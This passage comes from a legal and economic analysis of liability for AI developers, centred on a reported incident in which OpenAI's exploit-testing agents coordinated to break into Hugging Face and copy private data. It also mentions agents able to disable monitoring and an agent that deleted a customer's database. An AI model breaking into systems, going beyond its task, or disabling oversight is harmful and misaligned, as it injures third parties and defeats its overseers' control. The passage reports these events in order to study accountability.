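*Rylands v Fletcher*, the reservoir case, is a closer match. OpenAI had gathered many agents whose task was to exploit software, which made them very "likely to do mischief", and they escaped. The English rule's connection with land would still be an obstacle. An American claimant could instead argue that testing such agents without the usual safeguards is an abnormally dangerous activity. Few companies do this, so it fits that category better than selling a chatbot does.

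The hundredfold reduction weakens that claim. An abnormally dangerous activity is one that reasonable care can't make safe, but judging by OpenAI's figure, care would probably have helped a great deal. The claimant could reply that OpenAI had to switch the safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. That reply doesn't apply to monitoring, which wouldn't have changed the agents' abilities.

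Force majeure applies only where there is a contract. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and hosting companies normally forbid customers to break into their systems. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for breaking such a term, OpenAI would have to argue that its agents were beyond its reasonable control. The agents were beyond its control for several days, but only because of decisions that OpenAI did control, such as when to resume testing.

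Hugging Face could make a better argument against any customer who complained about a stolen dataset, because the attack came from outside its business. But a court that reasoned like the Brazilian judges in the bank fraud cases would probably treat intrusions as an ordinary risk of running a hosting platform.

### Negligence

Negligence fits the facts best, and the claimant could point to several precautions that OpenAI didn't take. OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June, extended its existing monitoring to these evaluations, or kept the tests paused after the outage until someone had worked out why the agents were attacking the service.

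OpenAI could also have rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck, and it is now expanding its training to do so. Before the intrusion, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident came from that group. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and a test of the limits of a model's ability needs some tasks that no model has solved. But many of the agents had found the correct answer days earlier and kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so the later part of the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

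The events of early July made the case for a pause much stronger under Hand's formula. Suppose a further two-week pause would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and a break-in at another company would do $20 million of harm. The pause would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. In April, a reduction that large might have seemed absurd. On 6 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents in this test had taken over one of its own systems, which made a reduction of that size plausible.

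OpenAI has a reasonable defence to the claim that it ignored the outage. Its staff closed the routes they had found, revoked credentials and told the vendor, as a competent security team would after any break-in. But they treated the event as an ordinary security problem, and the company then gave the same test to agents running the same research model, which weakens the defence.

The leaders of the response had never heard about the message board, but that would not help OpenAI much. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and the staff who handled the June alert had seen the message board.

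Causation is less certain than OpenAI's findings suggest, because an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, staff saw an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring and response rule in place in August would probably have prevented the intrusion, but it might still have happened if staff had had that monitoring and responded to alerts as they did in June.

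Hugging Face would also have trouble recovering its losses in negligence. It had to investigate the break-in and replace stolen credentials, and a court could class most of that cost as purely economic loss.

### An unreleased model as a product

Product liability fits the intrusion poorly because it applies to things that a business has sold or otherwise supplied, and the model that drove the intrusion was an internal prototype that no customer could use. By contrast, the coordinated California cases described by the National Law Review concern ChatGPT, which the people in those cases had used. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product", but his calling the prototype a product does not mean it was on the market.

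GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case because it was not a secret prototype. Its agents played a smaller part, which included copying some private data into a public dataset. But they ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, so a claimant would be complaining about a version that customers did not receive. The hundredfold figure would help OpenAI here, because it is some evidence that the models are much safer as sold.

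Without a product claim, OpenAI does not need the development-risk defence. The defence would probably fail if a model on sale had done the same thing. If the defect is a tendency to coordinate with other agents and break the rules of a task, an internal team had seen signs of it in May. If the defect is the previously unknown flaw in the other company's software, OpenAI's models found it within days of the restart, so the technology to discover it existed. OpenAI has since begun using its models to search its research systems for such weaknesses.

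The scale of the agents' cooperation may have been new to science. OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorization. Even if the scale was new in July 2026, a developer whose agents do the same thing now can't rely on its novelty.

### What the plaintiffs chose to claim

The two lawsuits over the intrusion avoid most of these difficulties by relying on other laws. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites AB 316, to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible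 for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

AB 316 removes one defence, but LASST must still prove its case under a provision that covers someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made the same point about hacking law in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*: "it's that you knowingly hack a website". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A court may require proof that OpenAI knew the agents were breaking into something, not just that they might. OpenAI could also point out that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

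California's attorney general relies on public nuisance and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state doesn't have to show that the prototype was a product or that a particular customer lost money. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

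The penalty would depend on what a court counted as violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes instead counted the people who received a misleading statement. A million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

The allegation of deception depends least on whether anyone could have predicted the attack, because it concerns what OpenAI told people. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If it did, and the assurances were untrue, it matters little how surprising the agents' behavior was or that other labs have the same technical problem.

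In its public nuisance claim, California asks the court to end what the state considers a continuing danger. OpenAI can answer that the intrusion is over, that it reached only five customer datasets, and that the company has since tightened its controls. California replies that similar attacks were discovered later, including one on foreign government databases holding health information. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state also relies on OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring. These later discoveries are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but they bear directly on whether the danger continues.

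Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have filed a formal answer to California's complaint. If OpenAI argues that nobody could have predicted what its agents would do, it will make it easier for California to argue that testing them is a danger to the public.

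## How each rule changes the incentive to test

Courts apply these doctrines after someone has been harmed, but a developer decides whether to test a model long before that. A legal rule therefore affects that decision mainly through what the developer expects to pay later. A company that can win its case by showing that it didn't know about a danger has a reason not to look for one.

### One test under four rules

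Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent. There is a 10 percent chance that training has left the agent with a dangerous behavior that would cause $100 million of harm to other people. A test that reliably reveals the behavior costs $2 million, and fixing it costs another $5 million.

Testing costs society an expected $2.5 million, which is $2 million for the test plus a 10 percent chance of paying $5 million for the fix. Not testing costs an expected $10 million, which is 10 percent of $100 million. The test is worth running, but the developer's choice depends on how much of that $10 million it would have to pay.

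| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | No test |
| Liability only for known risks | $0 | $2.5 million | No test |
| Constructive knowledge | $10 million | $2.5 million | Test |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $2.5 million | Test |

If the natural-hazard framing succeeds completely, the developer has no liability, so the $2 million test saves it nothing. If it ran the test anyway, it wouldn't pay for the fix, so its cost would be $2 million instead of $2.5 million.

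If the developer is liable only for risks it knows about, it owes nothing as long as it never tests for the behavior. If it tests and finds the behavior, it would owe $100 million for releasing the agent anyway, so it would pay for the fix. The developer would therefore turn down even a free test, because the test brings a 10 percent chance of a $5 million repair bill.

Constructive knowledge removes the advantage of not testing, because the developer is treated as knowing about behavior that a reasonable test would have revealed. Strict liability has the same effect here without any inquiry into what the developer knew. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a strictly liable party tries to minimize the cost of its precautions plus the harm it expects to cause, which is also the social goal.

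Strict liability doesn't make the developer run every possible test. If the test cost $12 million, the developer would be right to skip it, since testing would cost $12.5 million in expectation to avoid $10 million of harm. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* likewise argues that, for almost all products, removing every risk makes no economic sense.

The table leaves out the customers a developer could lose. If a scandal would cost the developer $30 million in lost business, a 10 percent chance of one is an expected loss of $3 million, and the developer would test even without liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue for this reason, among others, that product liability is often unwarranted where market forces and regulation are relatively strong. Their argument works better for an AI agent that harms its own users than for one that harms strangers. Jer Crane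 could warn other customers about the agent that deleted his database and could stop using it, but someone injured by another person's agent has no business to withdraw from the developer.

### Why negligence gives less certain results

The result for strict liability is a simple case of a more general one. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied parties who can pay to learn how dangerous their activity is before deciding how careful to be. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability leads these parties to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether a court asks only if the party took enough care or also asks if the party should have found out more.

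In another 1992 article, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can give parties too much reason to investigate, because a party that meets the standard of care doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the fix removes only 95 percent of the harm, and the test costs $9.2 million. Testing would then cost society an expected $10.2 million, including the harm left after a fix, which is slightly more than not testing would cost. But a developer that had fixed its agent would owe nothing for the remaining harm, so its own expected cost of testing would be only $9.7 million. If it would owe the full $100 million for an unfixed agent, it would run the test even though the test isn't worthwhile for society. A court could avoid this by first asking whether a reasonable developer would have paid for the test.

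Excessive testing is probably a minor worry for AI now, since the tests that matter most often cost little compared with the harm. A more serious limitation is that these results assume an uninsured party that doesn't mind risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can remove much of the reason to investigate, because an insured firm can protect itself against a danger without learning how large it is.

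### Tests that nobody has invented yet

Constructive knowledge and strict liability lead to different choices when no suitable test exists. Suppose the developer must first spend $4 million inventing one. Inventing the test, running it and fixing any problem would cost an expected $6.5 million, well below $10 million, so a strictly liable developer would do the research.

A defence for unknowable risks removes the developer's reason to invent a test. Without the test, nobody could have discovered the behavior, so the developer owes nothing. Inventing it costs the developer $6.5 million and removes the defence. The development-risk defence and the rule in *Feldman* both have this weakness, although it matters less for a failure that a tester could find just by talking to the model.

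Publishing the test would also remove the defence for every competitor whose models might behave the same way, raising each one's expected payment from nothing to $2.5 million. Companies protected by the defence therefore share an interest in not learning too much about their models, though a company that already has a safer model might benefit from raising its rivals' costs.

Strict liability doesn't completely solve the research problem either. Each developer would prefer a competitor to pay the $4 million and publish the result, because its cost would then fall from $6.5 million to $2.5 million. The encyclopedia entry *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) reviews work by economists and lawyers who noticed that safety research benefits firms that didn't pay for it. They suggested that putting full liability on the firm best placed to do the research might work better than dividing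 it among several. For AI, that firm would probably be the developer of the underlying model. A developer could also recover some of the cost by selling the test.

Judging a product by dangers discovered only after the sale, as in the asbestos case *Beshada*, is a form of hindsight liability. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar examined its effects in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1997). He later cited the 1998 journal version among studies showing that liability for products that seemed safe at launch can make safer products less likely to reach the market and stay there.

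That conclusion seems to contradict the example, in which hindsight liability makes a useful test worth paying for. The effect depends on what the developer can still do. Before release, it can respond to the threat of liability by investigating. If no affordable research would reveal the danger, it can only pay damages, raise its prices or withhold the product. Once it has sold the product, a new discovery can also expose it to claims over past sales, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about it.

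Henderson (2016) defends sparing innovators from liability for hidden, unknowable risks because that liability could threaten a firm's existence. Suppose the developer expects to earn $8 million from the agent, and no amount of research could produce a test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $10 million, so it wouldn't release the agent. That is a good result if the agent is worth less than $10 million to society, but a bad one if users would gain another $20 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for. Ramakrishnan makes this objection too.

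Ben-Shahar's encyclopedia entry distinguishes two effects. A firm will be less careful if courts don't hold it liable for harm it could have prevented. If they also hold it liable for harm it couldn't have prevented, it won't waste money on useless precautions, but it may give up a valuable activity. A defence for unknowable risks should therefore apply only if reasonable research would have failed to find the risk. Excusing a developer merely because nobody had done the research would also excuse harm that testing could have prevented.

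### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Even strict liability doesn't give the developer enough reason to test if it can pay only $20 million. Without the test, it expects to lose 10 percent of $20 million, or $2 million, which is less than the $2.5 million cost of testing. So it will skip the test, and the victims will bear most of the loss if the system fails. In this example, the developer needs at least $25 million at stake before testing is worthwhile.

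A low chance of being sued has the same effect. If a rich developer would have to pay for only one dangerous agent in five, because victims don't know what hurt them or can't prove it, its expected liability also falls to $2 million. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: inability to pay, the chance of escaping suit, administrative costs, and whether companies or regulators know more about the risk.

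Large AI companies could easily pay $100 million in damages, but they couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages, awarded on top of the victim's actual loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of something much worse. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in existing law: claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances.

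A variation on the earlier example shows how this would work. Suppose the developer can pay at most $1 billion. One in 100 agents with the dangerous behavior causes a $10 billion disaster, so the expected harm from a dangerous agent is still $100 million. Half of the dangerous agents also cause a separate, minor accident that does $2 million of damage.

Under ordinary strict liability, the developer expects to pay about $1.1 million if it doesn't test. Most of that comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of losing its entire $1 billion. It therefore saves money by skipping the $2.5 million precaution.

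Weil would make the developer pay for the disaster risk when a minor accident happens. A disaster would leave $9 billion of harm uncompensated, and one in 100 dangerous agents causes a disaster, so the expected uncompensated harm is $90 million per dangerous agent. Only half of those agents have a minor accident, so punitive damages would have to be $180 million per accident. The developer's expected cost without the test then rises to $10.1 million, equal to the total expected harm, so it runs the test.

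The court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. If it thought that one dangerous agent in 1,000 would cause a disaster, instead of one in 100, the award would fall to $18 million. The developer's expected cost would then be $2 million, too little to make it test. Relying on the court's estimate is a serious practical weakness, because experts disagree by much more than a factor of ten about some catastrophic risks from AI.

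Weil also concedes that liability might encourage companies to eliminate the warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In the example, if the developer could spend $1 million on training that eliminates the minor accidents but leaves the disaster risk unchanged, it would expect to pay $2 million in total, less than the cost of finding and fixing the underlying problem. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but a jury would need to understand the engineering well to apply it.

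Punitive damages can't raise the expected cost above $2 million for the developer that has only $20 million, because it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, however large the award. Weil's wider plan covers this gap with insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave in February, lists insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, along with strict liability and punitive damages.

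Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability has the advantage of directly addressing the central policy problem. The arithmetic supports Weil when a developer is well funded and its serious failures usually come with some warning, but not when a small company could do enormous harm or the first accident might be the disaster itself.

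### Test results as evidence

The example includes only what the developer spends on the test itself, but testing also produces records. If the developer finds a danger and fixes most of it, a claimant hurt by the rest can use the test report to show that the developer knew about it. If the developer's lawyers expected these records to add $8 million to its other legal costs, testing would cost $10.5 million, and even a strictly liable developer would stop testing.

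*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that American courts created this problem for chemicals. To win, a victim needs research linking the chemical to the illness. The manufacturer is best able to do that research, but if it does none, the victim usually has no case. If it finds a danger, it has supplied the victim's evidence. Even an exemplary testing program doesn't reliably protect the manufacturer in court.

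Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of chemicals in commerce. This figure doesn't show how much of the gap resulted from liability rules. Wagner also blames failures in the market and in government programs, and companies may have skipped tests on some chemicals because they looked harmless.

She acknowledges that her argument may not hold for harm that appears immediately, because the cause is then easier to establish. Crane, for example, knew within a day which agent had deleted his database. The argument applies much better when someone slowly becomes delusional over months of conversations with a chatbot, because the family would find it much harder to show what the chatbot contributed.

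The usual standard of proof can protect a developer from liability in every case. Suppose people who used a chatbot suffer $250 million of harm from breakdowns, but each can show only a 40 percent chance that the chatbot was the cause. A court that requires more than 50 percent would award them nothing, even though the chatbot probably caused about $100 million of the harm. Legal scholars call this the problem of "recurring misses", according to Ben-Shahar. Making the developer pay 40 percent of each loss would restore its reason to test. Ariel Porat and Alex Stein have gone further, proposing that the party who could most easily have prevented the uncertainty be held liable for it.

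Wagner also distinguishes ignorance that more testing would cure from questions that science can't practically answer. She cites a calculation that it would take three million exposed rodents and three million controls, kept for up to two years, to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. An AI developer would need about three million conversations without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that its chatbot fails in fewer than one conversation in a million. At ten cents each, those conversations would cost $300,000. Much more of the ignorance about AI is therefore curable than of the ignorance about chemicals, though the estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the developer can recognize the failure.

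Records can also discourage a company from acting on what it learns after a sale. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) describes a recall as a public "confession" from which earlier victims learn whom to sue. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the recall, although the label already mentioned the risk. Within a year of the recall, people had filed nearly 15,000 lawsuits.

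Suppose a chatbot has already done $60 million of harm that its victims blame on other things, and will do another $30 million next year. If the company says nothing, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody makes the connection and it has to pay the full $90 million, so its expected cost is $27 million. Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent next year's harm but bring claims for the earlier $60 million, so the company loses less by keeping quiet. It also has little reason to pay for a study that would confirm the danger, since it wouldn't act on the answer.

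An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can update it without announcing why, an option Bayer didn't have. Fixing the chatbot silently for $5 million would cut the company's expected cost to $23 million, because it would still face a 30 percent chance of paying for the earlier harm. Future users would be safer, which improves on a drugmaker's choice between a recall and silence. But the earlier victims wouldn't know what had happened to them, and other developers wouldn't learn to look for the same problem.

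Companies have some reason to fear that published safety information will lead to lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected reports of problems with 100 categories of medical device through a separate system that was closed to the public. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) uses this system to show that the public availability of such reports significantly affects how likely a lawsuit is. AI developers have a similar example in California's case against OpenAI, which relies partly on a report the company published.

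The effect of a bad test result depends on the rule. If the developer is liable only for risks it knows about, the claim against it may rest entirely on that result. Under constructive knowledge, the developer is also liable for risks it should have known about, so failing to test can count against it too, and destroying or avoiding records helps much less. Under strict liability, the records matter less, but they may still help a claimant prove the defect or obtain punitive damages.

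### Duties to publish the results

Making developers publish what they find can discourage them from testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows how, using a model in which a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and hides bad news. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the firm is hiding something or never tested.

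Suppose no one is liable for the agent's harm. The test costs $2 million, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of failing it. Passing would bring the developer $3 million of extra business, and announcing a failure would lose it $15 million, even if it then fixed the agent. If the developer can keep a failure secret, its expected gain before paying for the test is $2.7 million, so it tests. If it has to publish either result, the expected gain falls to $1.2 million, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't test. A law requiring publication, though meant to inform customers, would therefore leave them with less information.

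Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better, depending on how much more testing firms would do if they could keep the results secret and how valuable that testing would be. The same is true under negligence. Firms in their model take enough care to avoid liability, so customers bear any remaining harm and still care about the risk. Under strict liability, the choice between the two rules makes no difference, because customers will be fully compensated and don't need to know how dangerous the product is.

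The last result doesn't apply well to AI. Money can't fully compensate for a death, and people would want to know about that risk under any liability rule. The model also assumes that each firm makes a different product, so that nobody can learn about one firm's product from another's results. But AI developers use similar methods and often similar data. When one of them publishes a failure, the others learn what to test for, and that benefit doesn't depend on who pays the victims.

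*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), an earlier model, supports mandatory disclosure for sellers, because sellers who can withhold what they learn spend too much on acquiring information. Whether a disclosure duty does harm therefore depends partly on whether companies would otherwise test too much or too little. Companies seem more likely to test too little for AI dangers that fall on strangers, since their losses don't directly affect sales.

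### Possible remedies

Courts can apply constructive knowledge without any new institution, and it removes developers' incentive to avoid looking for failures. Its weakness is that a judge or jury has to decide after an accident which tests a reasonable developer would have run, when hindsight makes the right test look obvious. It also gives developers little reason to invent tests. It works best for failures that researchers have already described and can test for cheaply, such as sycophancy.

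Mandatory testing would give even the developer with only $20 million a reason to test, provided that the government could block the release of an untested agent. The developer would face that penalty before any harm occurred, regardless of its wealth. But regulators have to decide what the test covers. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test how poisonous the smoke is.

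An AI rule could easily have similar gaps, and they would matter more because models change so quickly. Dickinson warns that premature regulation can lock in early designs. A law could reduce that risk by requiring developers to choose and justify suitable tests, though inspectors would find this harder to enforce than a fixed list. If developers remained liable for dangers outside the required tests, they would have a reason to do more than the minimum. Required testing also makes a duty to publish results less harmful, because a company can no longer avoid bad results by not testing.

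Another approach is to protect companies that test and share the results. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity from liability as a "carrot" that governments could offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure.

The effect of that immunity depends on its conditions. If the developer becomes immune as soon as it tests its agent and publishes the result, it pays $2 million for the test and has no reason to spend $5 million on the fix. Unless publication causes someone else to prevent the harm, society's expected loss is $12 million, more than if nobody had tested. If the developer must also fix what it finds, the expected cost falls back to $2.5 million.

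Legislatures could instead bar claimants from showing the jury a developer's internal report, while leaving them free to prove the defect in other ways. Ben-Shahar suggests rules of evidence as one partial solution to the recall problem, along with other limits on liability.

This kind of protection would hurt victims less for AI than for drugs. A claimant's expert can rerun a test on the same model if the developer has to keep a copy and provide access, whereas no patient can repeat a five-year clinical trial. The claimant would still lose evidence of what the company knew, which matters for negligence and punitive damages. It would therefore make sense to protect only results that a company promptly shares with a regulator or other developers, and to withdraw the protection if the company ignores those results.

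### What happened in other industries

Economists have studied how liability affects research and new products, which is related to testing but not the same thing. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), they found a strong positive correlation between firms' spending on liability insurance and their research intensity. Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability costs raised research intensity by about 15 percent for the average firm, but that very high costs reduced it.

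This fits the theory that liability encourages firms to develop safer products until the costs become overwhelming. But comparing different firms at one time can't easily establish the cause. Companies with more inventive products may both do more research and face more claims. The research spending could also have paid for better safety tests or just for more attractive products.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found similar evidence in a 2017 study of American states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Medical-device patenting fell significantly in those states on average, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want devices that reduced the risk of injury.

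Galasso and Luo studied medical implants and found a large negative effect on patenting. Vitek, the leading maker of a type of jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had much more money. Other large suppliers became reluctant to sell materials to any implant maker. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had themselves failed. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to patenting for other devices.

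Patenting by American implant makers also fell relative to patenting by foreign makers, who could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants. The suppliers' own polymer patenting didn't fall significantly. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided.

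They suggest that AI could have the same problem, since many small companies depend on a few large suppliers and may go bankrupt when they cause harm. For instance, a model developer might respond to lawsuits by refusing to serve health startups. But DuPont sold a general material and warned implant makers that it wasn't responsible for testing their devices. An AI developer trains the behavior that may hurt someone, and it can test that behavior more easily than its customers can. The case for exempting it is therefore much weaker than it was for DuPont.

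Galasso and Luo looked more directly at lawsuits against manufacturers in their later study of 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a major case was active, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA to introduce a new product in the same category. The cases lasted about seven years on average. Other firms selling that kind of device also slowed down, but by less. The effect didn't spread to other categories, and firms resumed introducing new products soon after the litigation ended. The firms' patenting didn't slow.

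The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were also safer, judging by how often reports about them involved injury or death, and firms filed more safety-related patents. Among these results, this evidence comes closest to supporting the claim that liability makes companies look for dangers, although it measures safer products rather than the amount of testing. The slowdown in new products may partly reflect legal advice, since a redesign during a case can look like an admission that the old design was bad.

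Device makers generally needed FDA permission before they sold these products, so the study measures what lawsuits added to existing safety regulation. Lawsuits might do more for AI safety where no regulator requires tests, because there are more obvious problems left to find. But they might also do less, because seven years is longer than ChatGPT has existed, and a developer would probably have replaced a model several times before a court ruled on it.

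AI developers' behavior is suggestive but hard to interpret. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion, before any court had ruled on it. The company may have feared lawsuits, worried about its reputation or wanted to prevent another attack. To separate these motives, a researcher would need to compare how much similar developers tested before and after a change in the law that affected only some of them. EU countries are adopting new product liability rules at different times, but this may not provide a clean comparison because a developer usually sells the same model in all of those countries.

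## Insurance, compensation funds and liability caps

Damages compensate the victim and take money from the defendant, but a society can do these separately. British home insurers pay a levy to Flood Re, a scheme that has kept insurance affordable for houses in flood-prone areas since 2016. A family whose kitchen floods gets its money without anyone having to decide whether someone was at fault. If a badly built culvert caused the flood, the insurer can then sue the builder. The scheme excludes houses built since 2009 so that it doesn't encourage building on flood plains.

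AI losses could be handled in the same way. A common fund or an insurer would pay victims quickly, and someone would decide later who should bear the cost. That later decision determines whether developers have a reason to test their systems.

### What insurers cover now

Insurers wrote most existing business policies without AI in mind, so many neither explicitly grant nor exclude cover for it. The industry calls this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" problem of the 2010s. In 2017 the NotPetya malware crippled computers at the drugmaker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in 2024.

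The PocketOS deletion could lead to a similar argument. General liability policies usually cover injury and damage to physical property, which doesn't include electronic data under standard American wording. Cyber policies mainly cover break-ins, but the agent used a valid token. A professional liability policy might cover a software company's mistakes, though the insurer could dispute whether those include an agent's mistakes.

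Some insurers are explicitly excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to any use, deployment or development of AI. If a policyholder with such an exclusion is found liable but can't pay, the victim bears the loss, as they would if the failure were treated as a natural hazard.

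Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered it since 2018. A developer promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a similar policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. That policy pays when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment.

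The price of some AI insurance depends on test results. Munich Re's specialists examine a model and its test data to estimate the chance that it will perform worse than guaranteed, then set a price. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model will misread no more than 3 percent of invoices, and the model misreads 2 percent in a test of 10,000. If the insurer estimates a one-in-20 chance that the error rate will exceed 3 percent next year, and would then have to pay $2 million, the expected claim is $100,000. A vendor with better test results would pay less for cover.

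Test results are a poor basis for pricing insurance against rare disasters. If an agent makes no wrongful deletions in 10,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. Over 10 million real runs, it could make anywhere from zero to about 3,000 wrongful deletions. An insurer can't set a sensible price from that range, so it will probably charge a high premium, cap what it pays or refuse to offer cover.

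### One flaw, thousands of claims

Ordinary insurance works because policyholders rarely have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI agent in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million and, if the losses are independent, will almost never pay more than $130 million.

Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that a flaw affects all of them at once. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Hurricane losses follow this pattern, and insurers manage them by limiting how many houses they cover on one coast, holding extra capital and buying insurance of their own.

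Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, warn that a single model's failure may affect many applications, because a few developers supply many other firms. Insurers can't spread that risk by selling in more countries, as they can with floods, because the same model runs in all of them. They could limit how many of their customers depend on any one developer, but a customer may not know which model its suppliers use.

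The 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows the pattern in conventional software. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent. Unlike people facing a hurricane, AI developers can stop the hazard by withdrawing a faulty model once they notice the problem, but that won't help much if the damage happens within seconds.

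### A fund for unforeseeable harm

A compensation fund could pay victims whom neither insurance nor a lawsuit would help. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. They would compensate people who can't establish liability because the failure or the harm was unforeseeable, and people for whom a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive.

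Public agencies would run separate funds for different sectors, such as healthcare or transport. AI companies would have to take part, because a voluntary scheme would tend to attract the riskiest ones. Companies would pay in before anything went wrong, and riskier companies would pay more. A victim would file a claim explaining the grounds for compensation, and would give up the right to sue if they accepted an award.

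A compensation fund would fill a gap, because the first victim of a new and very rare failure may lose in court under the development-risk defence. The gap may be smaller than Erdélyi and Erdélyi believe, though. They assume that some AI failures are not legally foreseeable at all, but courts often ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable.

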